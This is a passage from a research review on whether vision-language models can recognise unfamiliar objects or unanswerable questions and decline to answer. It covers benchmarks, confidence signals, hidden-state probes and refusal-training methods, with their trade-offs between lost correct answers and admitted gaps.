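Wang and Nalisnick (2025), in *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, examined what models do when the right answer is not among the choices, and whether telling them they may decline changes what they do. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.2 11B and four Qwen models, all released between July 2024 and February 2025. They reached the same conclusions in the journal version, *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?* (2026).

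In one test, the models sorted 3,000 photographs into ten everyday categories such as cat, dog and automobile, with a prompt to reject any that didn't belong. Of the 1,200 that didn't belong, Qwen 2.5 72B rejected 98.6% and Llama 3.2 11B rejected 71.8%. Judging by its precision, Qwen rejected only about 1.6% of the photographs that did belong. These are good results, but a model can reject a picture of a banana without detecting anything unfamiliar, by recognizing the banana and finding no such category in the list.

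A medical version gave worse results. The models had to label heart recordings (ECGs) as normal or abnormal, and answer "unknown" if a picture did not look like an ECG or they could not classify it. The test set contained 1,000 real recordings and 500 random line patterns. GPT-4o-mini rejected all 500 patterns, but its precision of 0.36 means it also rejected about 890 of the real recordings. Wang and Nalisnick regard this as over-rejection, but the prompt invited "unknown" for recordings the model could not classify, and a model that can't read ECGs should decline to label them. Judging whether GPT-4o-mini rejected too many would require knowing how often it labels such recordings correctly when it has to answer.

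They also added noise, blur and other damage to 1,000 photographs. Llama called a cat in one noisy image a dog, but answered "unknown" when the prompt allowed that answer for ambiguous images. With this permission, all the models were more accurate on the images they did classify, and they rejected more images as the noise increased. Llama and the older Qwen 2 were sensitive to the wording of the permission.

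The same permission to decline hardly helped with galaxies. The models sorted 5,000 telescope images into four types, and the researchers used disagreement among human volunteers to measure how ambiguous each image was. Accuracy fell as disagreement rose, but the models did not decline the harder images often enough to offset the drop. The researchers also asked the models for 20 captions per image. The captions varied for damaged photographs, and varied more for those the model went on to reject, but they stayed much the same for ambiguous galaxies. Wang and Nalisnick attribute this to a model needing some knowledge of a subject before it can detect that an image is ambiguous. If they are right, permission to decline will help least with the objects most unfamiliar to the model.

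### Questions that the picture cannot answer

The simplest way to make a visual question unanswerable is to remove the picture. OpenAI did this with questions about charts in August 2025, and models answered anyway. This test measures whether a model makes up the contents of a missing picture, but not how it responds to a picture it is given.

*MoHoBench* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) pairs unaltered images with questions that can't be answered from the image alone. Four models, including o1 and GPT-4o, wrote the questions about 2,334 photographs and computer-generated images. One question asks why elephants have gathered near water, which the picture doesn't reveal. Another wrongly assumes there is a blizzard in a picture of snowy tundra, a third asks whether the scene evokes the interconnectedness of all living beings, and a fourth refers only to "the thing". The researchers then ran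 five strong models on the questions and kept only the ones that at least three models tried to answer. After further checks, 12,158 questions remained.

The tests covered 28 models from 2024 and early 2025, and o3-mini classified each reply as a refusal or not. The average refusal rate was 21.3%. Llama-3.2-90B-Vision had the highest rate at 55.3%, and QVQ-72B-Preview, a model of similar size, had the lowest at 7.4%. Excluding OpenAI's models, size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in refusal rate.

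The filter removed the questions that were easiest for strong models to decline, so refusal rates on a random sample of unanswerable questions would probably be higher. About a third of the questions are subjective, and most models declined fewer than 5% of those. It isn't obvious that they should have declined more, because a user who asks what feeling a scene evokes may want an opinion, and a reply presented as an opinion doesn't mislead anybody. The set also has no answerable questions, so it cannot be used to measure over-refusal.

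When Zhu and colleagues added random noise to some of the images, the five models they tested generally declined less often. The team suspects that a noisy image still shows enough shapes for a model to keep guessing. Wang and Nalisnick found that noise made models decline more often, but their prompt allowed the models to decline and their questions were answerable without the noise.

*VisionTrap* (2025) comes closer to unfamiliar objects because many of its pictures show things that don't exist. Its 300 images include AI-generated pictures of animals fused with machines and of impossible scenes, as well as characters from fiction or myth. Each picture has five questions, for 1,500 in total. One question about a horse with mechanical parts is "What does this mechanical horse consume to keep its machinery operational?" The prompt told models to return the number 5 if they considered the answer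 uncertain, and included sample replies such as "It is impossible to answer." The table shows how often they did so for the fused animals, with and without four wrong answer options.

| Model | Declined with options | Declined without options |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 33.6% | 81.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.0% | 69.6% |
| LLaVA 7B | 3% | 97.2% |

Every model answered more often when given options, even though none of the options was correct. Without options, the models declined far more often than MoHoBench's average or the models in He and Chen's study, which gave no hint that declining was possible. LLaVA declined nearly all the answerable questions in a comparison set, so its 97.2% rate is little evidence that it can recognize unanswerable ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined about 15% of that set, against 60% of the unanswerable questions.

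Some of the labels are open to dispute. "How does Zeus generate electricity?" counts as unanswerable, although a reply that described the myth and identified it as a myth would be accurate. Zeus is also familiar to these models. A model may recognize both the horse and the machinery in the mechanical horse, but nobody has decided what the invented creature runs on. More training data would not settle that, whereas one labelled photograph might be enough for a model to identify the planimeter.

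### What counts as a refusal

The tests also define refusals differently. Zhu and colleagues count an indirect reply such as "This is a complex question" as a refusal if it contains no definite answer. Suresh and colleagues used the same questions but count hedged answers as attempts. In VisionTrap, only the number 5 counts as a refusal. Some models wrote that a question's premise was nonsensical but still chose one of the options, and the researchers recorded those replies as answers.

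The test in *What Makes LVLMs Hallucinate Less?* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes 100 questions with no certain answer, such as "In which city was this photo taken?" Six models rated each reply from 0 for a definite statement to 1 for an uncertain one. Out of 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70.0, Grok 4 58.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro 54.3 and GPT-5 38.6. These four models, all from 2025, were also among the six judges, so each helped rate its own replies. LLaVA-1.6, an older open model, scored 60.0, higher than all but Claude Sonnet 4.5.

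The six judges gave similar ratings, but they all followed the same flawed instruction. Suppose a model replies, "The photo doesn't show which city this is." Zhu and colleagues would count this as a refusal, which is the reply they want. A judge following the instruction from He and colleagues could rate it near 0, because it is a clear, definite statement. The judge would rate "Possibly Lisbon, though it's hard to say" much higher, even if nothing in the photo suggested Lisbon. GPT-5's low score could therefore come from confident guesses, firmly worded refusals, or both.

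Judges make mistakes whichever definition they use. In MoHoBench, the automatic judgements differed from human ones for about 9% of the replies checked, which is a lot when the average refusal rate is 21.3%. A difference of a few points between two models on that test may come from judging errors.

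## Measurements of whether a model can tell that an object is unfamiliar

A model that misnames an unfamiliar object may have no internal sign that the name is a guess, or it may have one and still give the name without hedging. Prompting or training might be enough to fix the second problem, but the first requires a better model or a separate detector. Researchers test which case applies by computing a familiarity signal for many answers and checking whether it is lower for the wrong ones.

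### The probability of the answer's words

The cheapest signal uses the token probabilities that the model computes anyway. Their product shrinks as a reply gets longer, so researchers often use perplexity, which averages over the n tokens of the answer:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × [log P(token 1) + … + log P(token n)] )

A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every token a probability of 1, and higher values mean less confidence. Perplexity can be calculated without generating extra replies, but the developer of a closed model may not reveal the probabilities. Someone also has to choose a cut-off using questions with known answers.

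Averaging over tokens can hide a model's uncertainty about a name. Suppose a model writes "pantograph" as three tokens with probabilities of 0.40, 0.99 and 0.99. The perplexity is about 1.37, the same as for a one-token name with a probability of 0.73. But the model gave only 0.40 to the first token, which determined the name, and the other two tokens completed the word.

Probability also depends on wording. A model that splits its probability between "sofa" and "couch" looks unsure of an object it knows. The opposite error is worse for users. A model may call a planimeter a "pantograph" with a probability of 0.95, the same probability it might give "teapot" for a teapot.

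### Confidence stated in words

A user can ask the model how sure it is, either in the same request as the question or in a follow-up. This takes a few extra tokens or one more request, and it works with closed models. If the model has to choose between "certain" and "uncertain", the user doesn't need to set a cut-off.

However, the model produces the word "certain" the same way it produces the name, by predicting likely tokens, and nothing in that process ties the word to how often the model is right. With a follow-up request, the conversation already contains "This is a pantograph", which can make the model more likely to agree with it. The model may therefore misname an object and then describe the wrong name as certain.

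### Agreement among repeated answers

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. The program first generates a reference answer by always picking the most likely token. It then generates more answers at a higher temperature, a setting that makes it pick less likely tokens more often. Suppose the reference answer for the planimeter is "pantograph" and ten further replies contain these names:

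| Name in the reply | Replies |
|---|---|
| Pantograph | 4 |
| Copying pantograph | 1 |
| Proportional divider | 2 |
| Drawing compass | 2 |
| Planimeter | 1 |

Five of the ten replies mean the same as the reference answer, so the agreement is 0.5. If the cut-off is 0.7, the system treats the object as unfamiliar. Counting only exact matches would give 0.4, because one of the five is worded differently, so a second model usually judges whether answers match in meaning. The count does not identify the one reply that was right.

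Agreement does not reflect how the other five replies are divided. If all five had said "proportional divider", the agreement would still be 0.5, but the model would have only two candidates and could hedge by listing both. Entropy does reflect this difference. It is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of replies with each meaning. It is 1.76 bits for the replies in the table and 1 bit for an even split between two names.

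Measuring agreement across ten samples takes about eleven times as much compute as producing one answer, plus the compute for comparing the samples. Agreement measures how stable an answer is, and a wrong answer can be very stable. If the model calls the planimeter a "pantograph" all ten times, the planimeter scores 1.0, the same as a teapot that the model names correctly all ten times.

### Three signals on the same questions

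In *Do LVLMs Know What They Know?*, Ding, Ni and Bi (2025) compared these signals on the open models Qwen2.5-VL-7B, LLaVA-v1.5-7B and DeepSeek-VL2-16B. They used 500 questions from Visual7W, which tests basic understanding of pictures; 550 from Dyn-VQA, which requires outside knowledge and several steps of reasoning; and 550 from MMMU Pro, which contains expert-level questions.

The researchers measured stated confidence by prompting the model to add "certain" if it was sure its answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise. In a two-step version, the model answered first and judged its answer in a second request. To measure agreement, the researchers compared ten sampled answers with a reference answer, using the small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B to judge whether each one matched. They set the cut-offs for agreement and perplexity on separate labelled questions.

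Their main measure, alignment, is the share of questions on which the signal indicated confidence in a correct answer or uncertainty about a wrong one. The table gives the percentages for Visual7W. The last row gives the score for a signal that always indicates uncertainty, calculated from the models' accuracy when they only had to answer.

| Signal | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA-v1.5 | DeepSeek-VL2 |
|---|---|---|---|
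| Stated with the answer | 58.4 | 41.4 | 28.2 |
| Stated in a second request | 55.0 | 42.2 | 47.8 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 57.0 | 70.8 | 64.6 |
| Perplexity | 60.2 | 70.6 | 62.8 |
| Always "uncertain" | 52 | 58 | 52 |

Perplexity and agreement beat the constant answer by 5 to 13 points. Stated confidence often did worse than the constant answer, mainly because the models labeled wrong answers as certain. In the two-step version, LLaVA labeled its answers as certain on 99.8% of the Visual7W questions but got only 42% of them right.

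High alignment on a test as hard as Dyn-VQA is weak evidence that a model can tell what it knows, because rating every answer uncertain would also score well. Agreement among samples reached an alignment of 89.8% for LLaVA, but LLaVA answered only about 10% of the questions correctly, so rating every answer uncertain would have scored just under 90%. Agreement rated 98.7% of LLaVA's answers uncertain. For DeepSeek-VL2, agreement and the constant rating both scored 80.3%.

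Qwen2.5-VL often repeated the same wrong answer. On Dyn-VQA, the agreement signal rated 54% of the model's answers confident, and about three quarters of those were wrong. Ding and colleagues tried to reduce this repetition by rewording the question for each sample. Confident wrong answers fell from 40.2% of questions to 2.7%, but the signal also rated about 90% of Qwen's correct answers uncertain. A system that declined whenever the signal rated an answer uncertain would therefore make few errors but withhold most of the model's correct answers.

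Stated confidence also changed with details of the request that had little to do with the question:

- When the second request began by telling the model that its answer was probably wrong, all three models switched to "uncertain" on at least 93% of the questions in every dataset.
- DeepSeek-VL2 called 78.8% of its Dyn-VQA answers uncertain when it received a picture and a typed question. When the researchers printed the question inside the picture instead, the figure fell to 22.7%, although accuracy rose only from 14.6% to 20.8%.

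Asking a model to state its confidence can make its answers less accurate. DeepSeek-VL2 answered 47.6% of the Visual7W questions correctly when it only had to answer, but 18.4% when it also had to state its confidence in the same reply. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy fell by about four percentage points.

These signals predict whether an answer is right, which is not quite the same as whether the object is familiar.

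### Recognizing an object and recalling facts about it

Suppose a model correctly answers "a planimeter" when shown a photograph of one and asked what it is. It also answers "area" when a user types, "What does a planimeter measure?" But when the user shows it the photograph and asks, "What does this instrument measure?", it answers "angles". The model can identify the object and can state the fact, but it fails to connect them. Asking the user for the name would not help, because the model can already supply it. It would be better to have the model name the object before answering.

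Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, measured how often this happens. They tested seven models from the InstructBLIP, LLaVA and GPT-4 families on pictures of everyday things, dishes and landmarks. They wrote questions about each entity with the help of Wikipedia and a language model, and added arithmetic questions about pictures of handwritten digits. For each model, they kept a question only if the model

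1. named the entity in the picture correctly,
2. answered correctly when it had both the picture and the name, and
3. did not get the answer right with an uninformative picture and no name.

On average, 792 questions remained for each combination of model and dataset. The models answered 84.7% of them correctly when the question named the entity and the picture was uninformative, but 42.1% when they had the picture without the name. For example, LLaVA-Vicuna-7B correctly answered 1882 when asked what year Stonehenge became legally protected, but answered 1970 when it was shown a picture of Stonehenge and asked about "the landmark". The gap was widest for digits, at 98.7% against 31.3%, even though the models had correctly read every digit in the test.

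The second filter exaggerates the gap somewhat, because it keeps only questions that the model has already answered correctly when given the object's name. The prompt also required a direct answer, so the models could not write out the name first. Ashok and colleagues reply that writing the name first uses more tokens and may fail in a crowded picture, where the model can leave out the object that matters. Even allowing for both limitations, the results show that a model can name an object and still fail to use what it knows about it.

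### Classifiers trained on hidden states

Ashok and colleagues then looked for signs of these failures inside LLaVA-Vicuna-7B. A language model processes its input in a series of layers, and each layer represents every token as a list of numbers called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state h and outputs a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w · h + b)

Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b on examples labelled, for instance, "answered correctly" and "answered wrongly". The trained probe takes very little compute to run and can give a score before the model writes its reply. But it needs labelled examples, and it also needs access to the model's internals, so outsiders cannot use one on a closed model. It can also miss a misrecognized object if that object's hidden state is similar to those of familiar objects.

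The researchers trained probes on the final token's hidden state at layer 20 to predict whether the model would fail to connect the picture to the fact. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions. The middle columns show the results of always predicting the more common outcome and of using a perplexity cut-off.

| Dataset | More common outcome | Perplexity | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 81.5 | 55.0 | 99.3 |
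| Everyday things | 64.0 | 65.0 | 98.1 |
| Dishes | 66.5 | 67.7 | 94.6 |
| Landmarks | 52.8 | 68.3 | 92.6 |
| OK-VQA | 51.3 | 60.2 | 64.3 |

The reported accuracy of over 92% is for the four datasets built for the study. On OK-VQA, an existing collection of questions that require general knowledge, the probe was only about four points better than perplexity.

The probes could have scored this high without detecting a general sign of failure. Ashok and colleagues paired each question with five pictures of the same entity. If those five were split between the training and test sets, a probe could score well by recognizing the question. The paper does not describe how the researchers divided the examples. With digits, a probe might partly detect whether the question asks for addition or for multiplication, which is harder.

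A stricter test is to train a probe on some datasets and use it on another. When the researchers combined a probe trained this way with perplexity, the system answered more questions than with perplexity alone. They call the 7.87% gain in coverage "absolute", but it is the average of the relative increases. In percentage points, coverage rose by about 3.8 and the error rate fell by about 0.3. On OK-VQA, the probe did better alone than in combination, with coverage of 66.6% against 58.0% for perplexity alone and a slightly lower error rate. So some of what the probes learned carried over to new data, though much less than the 92% figure would lead one to expect.

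None of this shows that a probe can detect an unfamiliar object. The four purpose-built datasets contain only entities that the model had correctly named, so they exclude objects it cannot name, such as the planimeter in the original example.

### What a probe may be reading

A probe's success shows that a hidden state contains information that separates two groups of examples, but that information may not concern what the model knows. Suppose a researcher collects 500 photographs of obscure instruments from museum archives and 500 photographs of household objects from shops. A probe could separate them almost perfectly by detecting the grey background in the museum photographs. It would then classify a teapot photographed by a museum as unfamiliar and a planimeter photographed by a shop as familiar.

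An early study, *The First to Know* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), trained linear classifiers on the scores that a vision-language model gives to every token in its vocabulary just before it writes the first one. The classifiers could use these scores to identify unanswerable visual questions, but scores from later in the reply were less informative. Features from CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text and writes no answers, were also strongly predictive, so the researchers concluded that the datasets might be biased. Similarly, He and Chen found that a classifier could identify unanswerable questions without seeing the pictures.

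Some controls can rule out particular shortcuts. If researchers shuffle the labels and the probe still scores well on test data, their procedure is leaking information. Matched pairs that differ in one respect remove many accidental differences, such as the background. Testing on a different dataset shows whether the probe depends on features peculiar to the first one. Researchers can also keep only the cases where the model answered when it should have declined, to check that the probe isn't just detecting an upcoming refusal.

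### Missing evidence in videos

Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, ran all of these controls, although they tested missing evidence and not unfamiliar objects. Their benchmark contains 1,404 pairs of items based on simulated videos of balls, dice, ramps and other simple objects. One item in each pair has an answer and the other does not:

- In 202 pairs, a wall hides the decisive event in the unanswerable version.
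- In 500 pairs, the unanswerable video stops before an unpredictable outcome, such as where a ball lands.
- In the other 702 pairs, the video stays the same but the question becomes unanswerable, as in "What is the weight of the red color?"

The team tested 16 models. The standard prompt did not mention declining, while a second prompt told the models to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient. Three language models judged the replies and counted a hedged answer as an answer. The table gives results for five models, averaged over the four datasets.

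| Model | Declined unanswerable items: standard prompt | With permission | Declined answerable items: standard prompt | With permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 78% | 1.5% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 83% | 1.5% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 10% | 57% | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 28% | 39% | 1.1% | 8.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 43% | 76% | 2.8% | 25.6% |

Allowing the larger models to decline only slightly hurt their performance on answerable items. Gemma 4 E4B, a small model, declined a quarter of the items it should have tried to answer.

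Pramono and colleagues combine the results into one score:

score = accuracy on answerable items × max(0, share of unanswerable items declined − share of answerable items declined)

A model that always answers or always declines scores 0. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest under the standard prompt, at 0.292. That prompt told each model that its output would guide a robot in real time, that efficiency mattered and that it should finish with a final answer. These instructions may have discouraged models from declining, so they might decline more often in an ordinary conversation.

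The models declined faulty questions about four times as often as questions about videos that lacked the evidence. In samples from six models, 87% to 99% of the answers to unanswerable questions described something the video did not show. Among the models that wrote out their reasoning, 17% to 24% of these failures included doubts in the reasoning that the final answer left out.

The researchers trained probes on the hidden states of Qwen3-VL-8B to test whether those states separated answerable from unanswerable items. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset reached a perfect AUROC of 1.0 from the first layer onwards. Two other models gave the same result, and shuffling their labels lowered the AUROC to about 0.5, so the perfect score did not come from leaked labels. The score is still weak evidence that the model registers doubt, because a probe can detect a wall or a shortened video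 even if the hidden states carry no sign that the question is unanswerable. The researchers acknowledge this and base their claims on tests across datasets.

In those tests, the AUROC for Qwen3-VL-8B ranged from 0.57 to 0.91 over twelve combinations of training and test data. The highest value came from a probe trained on videos with hidden events and tested on complete videos with faulty questions. The test videos had no walls, so the probe can't have worked by detecting them. When the team kept only the unanswerable items that the model had answered, along with their matched partners, the range was 0.51 to 0.88. Probes on Gemma 4 E4B and LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B also worked across most of the datasets. Shifting the hidden states in the direction associated with unanswerable items made all three models decline more often, but for Qwen3-VL-8B this worked only when the prompt permitted declining.

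These values are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the test labels to choose the best of 37 layers for each combination. A developer with no labels for the new data would have to choose the layer in advance.

Pramono and colleagues conclude that the models detect missing evidence but fail to express it. The results support this for some kinds of missing evidence in three open models, whose signals transferred well between some datasets and barely at all between others. They do not establish it for the closed models, because the team could not examine those models' hidden states. Simulated videos also make the gaps in evidence unusually clear-cut. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (2026) instead uses videos that show a scene but happen not to contain the answer. It changes either the question or the video to see which one a model's response follows.

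A signal of this kind might not flag a clear photograph of a planimeter, because the photograph is not missing any evidence. Wang and Nalisnick's galaxy experiment is consistent with this, since permission to decline barely helped on images that human volunteers found ambiguous.

### Signals for known and unknown names

Work on text comes closer to measuring familiarity itself. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's hidden states into many features, each active on only a few inputs. They sorted names of athletes, films, songs and cities by whether the model could recall facts about them. Some features were mostly active on the known names and others on the unknown ones, and changing these features affected whether the model declined to answer.

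*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features linked to being unable to answer are active by default, and features for known entities suppress them. The researchers suggest that some false answers arise when a name is familiar enough to suppress these features but the model lacks the fact the user wants.

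Both studies used text prompts. If a similar mechanism operates on images, it could fail on the objects that matter most here, which are unfamiliar objects that the model mistakes for familiar ones. For example, a planimeter mistaken for a pantograph might activate the features for a known object. Names in text are not usually confused this way because the model receives their exact spelling.

A direct test on images would need two models that know different objects. Suppose one can name planimeters but not sextants, and the other the reverse. Researchers could train a probe on each model using other objects, then show both models the same photographs of the two instruments. Probes that detect each model's own knowledge would flag the sextant in the first model and the planimeter in the second, whereas probes that detect rare images or odd-looking instruments would score each photograph similarly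 in both models. Suitable objects should be easy to find, because models differ widely in which cars and aircraft they can name. Neither Ashok and colleagues nor Pramono and colleagues ran this comparison, so their results don't show whether a model can tell that a clearly visible object is new to it.

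## Training experiments on refusal, and what refusal costs on known objects

Even if a model has no reliable internal signal that an object is unfamiliar, developers can train it to decline. But the model may simply learn to decline more often. It would then misname fewer unfamiliar objects, such as planimeters, but also stop naming some familiar ones, such as hammers and teapots.

### Labelling what one model knows

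Song and colleagues built a training set that comes close to the planimeter case. They call it Visual-Idk, for "I don't know", and its labels depend on the model they want to train. They made it in three steps:

1. They started with InfoSeek, a collection of questions that ask for facts about pictured entities, many of them rare. A stronger model, Qwen2.5-VL, kept only items with a clear picture, a precise answer and a question that requires outside knowledge. This removed questions that a model could answer by reading text in the picture.
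2. The model they wanted to train answered each question ten times at a high temperature. If at least 70% of the answers were right, the question counted as known, and otherwise as unknown.
3. They turned each question into a preference pair. For a known question, the better reply was the correct answer and the worse one was "I don't know". For an unknown question, the better reply was "I don't know" and the worse one was the wrong answer that the model had given with the most confidence.

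The resulting dataset had 20,000 training questions and 3,000 test questions, about 60% of them known. A model that named the planimeter correctly in nine of ten samples would learn to keep naming it, while one that did so in three would learn to decline.

The 70% cut-off serves as the threshold in Chow's rule. It suits a user for whom a wrong answer is about 2.3 times as bad as a right answer is good. A user with a different trade-off would need different labels and another training run. The labels also don't show whether the model failed to recognize the entity or recognized it but lacked the fact.

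### Four ways to train on the same labels

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses only the better reply in each pair, and its loss is again −log P(reply | image, question). If the model gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.01 for the planimeter, the loss on that example is 4.6, compared with 0.69 at a probability of 0.5. The same refusal is the target for 40% of the examples, so making it more likely for every picture lowers the loss on all of those examples. SFT discourages refusals on known objects only indirectly, because raising the probability of the right name leaves less for other replies, including refusals.

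Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses both replies, with the loss given in the first section. It depends on how far each probability has moved from its value in the reference model P₀. Suppose P₀ gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.02 and "pantograph" 0.40, and training changes these to 0.20 and 0.10. With β = 0.1, a common setting, the loss is

−log σ( 0.1 × [ log(0.20/0.02) − log(0.10/0.40) ] ) = −log σ(0.37) ≈ 0.53

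The loss was 0.69 at the start of training, when neither probability had moved. For a teapot that the model knows, the two replies swap places in the formula. The loss then rises if "I don't know" becomes more likely relative to "teapot", so DPO penalizes over-refusal directly.

The other two methods do without a reference model. Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) raises the better reply and lowers the worse one in a single objective. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) adds a preference term to the SFT loss:

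loss = SFT loss + λ × ( −log σ( log [ odds(better) / odds(worse) ] ) ), where odds = P / (1 − P)

The first part makes the better reply more likely, the second widens its lead over the worse one, and λ sets the balance between the two parts.

### Correct answers lost and gaps admitted

The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5 7B, a model from 2023, when the prompt did not mention declining. The figures are percentages of all test questions. The third column counts refusals on unknown questions, which make up 40% of the test, so it cannot exceed 40. The last two columns combine the outcomes with different weights.

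| Training | Correct answers | Gaps admitted | Sum | Sum if a correct answer counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 1.8 | 47.6 | 93.4 |
| SFT | 34.4 | 32.7 | **67.1** | 101.5 |
| DPO | 51.9 | 5.5 | 57.4 | **109.3** |
| CPO | 44.4 | 13.9 | 58.3 | 102.7 |
| ORPO | 45.9 | 14.1 | 60.0 | 105.9 |

SFT taught the model to decline about four in five of the unknown questions, but the model lost a quarter of its correct answers. SFT scores highest if a correct answer and declining an unknown question count equally, as they do in Song and colleagues' main score. DPO scores highest if a correct answer counts twice as much, and the two methods tie when it counts about 1.55 times as much. The researchers prefer ORPO for its balance, but it does not come first in this table at any weighting.

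Neither sum fully applies Chow's payoffs, because the questions missing from both columns include over-refusals, which earn nothing, and wrong answers, which lose points. Song and colleagues define over-refusal but give no figure for it. After SFT, at least 25.6% of all test questions were known ones that the model either declined or got wrong. The labels are also rough, because the untrained model correctly answered 45.8% of the questions although 60% counted as known, so it missed roughly a quarter or more of the known ones.

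The researchers say DPO started from the SFT model. If so, it undid most of what SFT had taught, since the rate at which the model admitted not knowing fell from 32.7% to 5.5%. This may be because "I don't know" was the worse reply in six out of ten preference pairs.

A prompt achieved some of the same effect with a much smaller loss of correct answers. The researchers told the model, without any refusal training, to say "I don't know" when it did not know, and included one example of an answer and one of a refusal. Admitted gaps rose from 1.8% to 12.4%, while correct answers fell by only 0.3 percentage points. In the 13B version of LLaVA, admitted gaps rose from 4.3% to 19.8%, and correct answers again fell by 0.3 points.

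The study's abstract reports a rise from 57.9% to 67.3%, which compares the sums for the untrained 7B model and for CPO in this prompted setting. SFT with the prompt made the model very cautious, and correct answers fell from 45.5% to 27.6%. In the 13B model, SFT with the prompt had a lower sum than the prompt alone, at 67.3% against 69.4%. ORPO with the prompt reached 76.6%.

### Tests on science, blurred and medical images

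Song and colleagues then tested the trained 7B models on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, without further training. They repeated the ten-sample check and balanced the questions so that half were known. With the prompt, the sum was 56.1% for the untrained model, 59.5% for SFT, 60.1% for DPO, 62.6% for CPO and 63.8% for ORPO. Only DPO also raised the share of correct answers, from 30.3% to 33.9%. The gains are modest, since a model that declined everything would have scored 50%, but they suggest that the models learned more than a list of entities to avoid.

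The other two tests are much weaker evidence. One used unanswerable questions from VizWiz, a collection of photographs and questions from blind people, and the other used medical images from PMC-VQA. On both, the researchers counted every refusal as right and every answer as wrong, so a model that always declined would score 100%. SFT scored 95.6% on VizWiz, and CPO scored 93.9% on the medical images. The VizWiz pictures were blurred or poorly framed, so they test how a model handles missing evidence rather than unfamiliar objects. The medical questions do have answers. The researchers assumed that LLaVA would not know them, but did not check each question as they had on their own dataset.

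### Which answers the refusals replace

In *Drawing the Line*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had earlier trained the same LLaVA models with similar labels. They also sampled several answers per question, but used two cut-offs, 80% and 20%, and labelled everything in between as mixed. They then added questions that the picture could not answer. They made some by pairing a question with the wrong picture, and used GPT-4o to write others that rested on false assumptions or missing information.

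Their supervised method, IDK-IT, trained on about 11,000 examples and left out the mixed questions. Their preference method, CA-DPO, used about 24,000 pairs and included them. For a mixed question on which the model was right a fraction c of the time, the loss was

c × loss(right answer over wrong answer) + (1 − c) × loss(refusal over wrong answer)

where each part is an ordinary DPO loss. If the model named an instrument correctly in 60% of its samples, training put a weight of 0.6 on naming it and 0.4 on declining, with a wrong name as the worse reply in both.

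The researchers scored a right answer as 1, a refusal as 0 and a wrong answer as −1. These are the scores Kalai and colleagues propose for a confidence target of 50%.

Comparing a model's refusals with random ones shows roughly how well it chose what to decline. A model that answers 78.6% of questions correctly, then declines 17.6% of all questions at random, should lose 0.786 × 17.6 ≈ 13.9 points of accuracy. If it loses much less, it has mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. The table shows this comparison for LLaVA-1.5 7B on four benchmarks outside the training data. Each cell gives the share of questions declined, the points of accuracy lost, and the loss expected from random refusals.

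| Benchmark | Original accuracy | IDK-IT: declined / lost / random | CA-DPO: declined / lost / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA (general knowledge) | 78.6 | 36.2 / 23.1 / 28.5 | 17.6 / 6.3 / 13.9 |
| GQA (contents of a scene) | 59.7 | 23.9 / 9.2 / 14.2 | 13.0 / −0.8 / 7.7 |
| MMBench (general skills) | 62.8 | 39.1 / 16.4 / 24.5 | 18.1 / 4.4 / 11.4 |
| MMMU (expert knowledge) | 34.7 | 69.7 / 19.5 / 24.2 | 56.7 / 15.0 / 19.7 |

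CA-DPO lowered scores on the first three benchmarks by less than half as much as random refusals would have. On GQA the score rose slightly, so training must also have improved some of the answers. The model trained with IDK-IT declined about twice as often and was worse at selecting which questions to decline.

Both methods did worst on MMMU, where LLaVA most often lacks the answer. CA-DPO declined more than half the questions and lost about three quarters as many correct answers as it would have by declining the same number at random. A model that declined every question would score 0 on the researchers' metric, so the rise from −30.6 to −4.0 with CA-DPO and to 0.1 with IDK-IT makes the improvement look larger than it is.

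Weighting the two parts of the loss by c raised the average score on outside benchmarks to 31.7, from 26.1 for ordinary DPO with the same pairs. Ordinary DPO reached 30.1 when Wang and colleagues used only the "refusal over wrong answer" pairs for mixed questions.

Prompting did not work as well here as in the Visual-Idk study. When a prompt without examples told the 7B model to decline if it lacked information, the model declined 26.2% of the A-OKVQA questions. Its accuracy fell by 21.8 points, slightly more than the 20.6 points expected if it had declined questions at random. The small loss of accuracy from prompting in the Visual-Idk study may therefore depend on the two examples in that study's prompt or on the type of question.

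### Mixing in ordinary questions

Chandu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Certainly Uncertain*, gave each question the same label for every model. "I don't know" is the right reply to about half of the roughly 178,000 questions in their dataset. To make some questions, they used a program to erase an object from a photograph and fill in the background, so that a question about the object no longer had an answer. For others, they gave GPT-4 a detailed caption and had it write one answerable and one unanswerable question.

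The unanswerable questions fall into five groups: those that need knowledge from outside the picture, are too complex to answer exactly, concern something missing from the picture, concern the past or future, or are ambiguous. Only the first group resembles the planimeter case, and it makes up about an eighth of the unanswerable training questions. Its questions are labelled unanswerable for every model, so a model that has the outside knowledge still learns to decline them.

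The preprint *Certainly Uncertain* (2024) reports how this training affected ordinary performance. The table gives scores on VQAv2, a standard set of questions about everyday photographs, and on UNK-VQA, one of the refusal tests mentioned earlier. Both models date from 2023.

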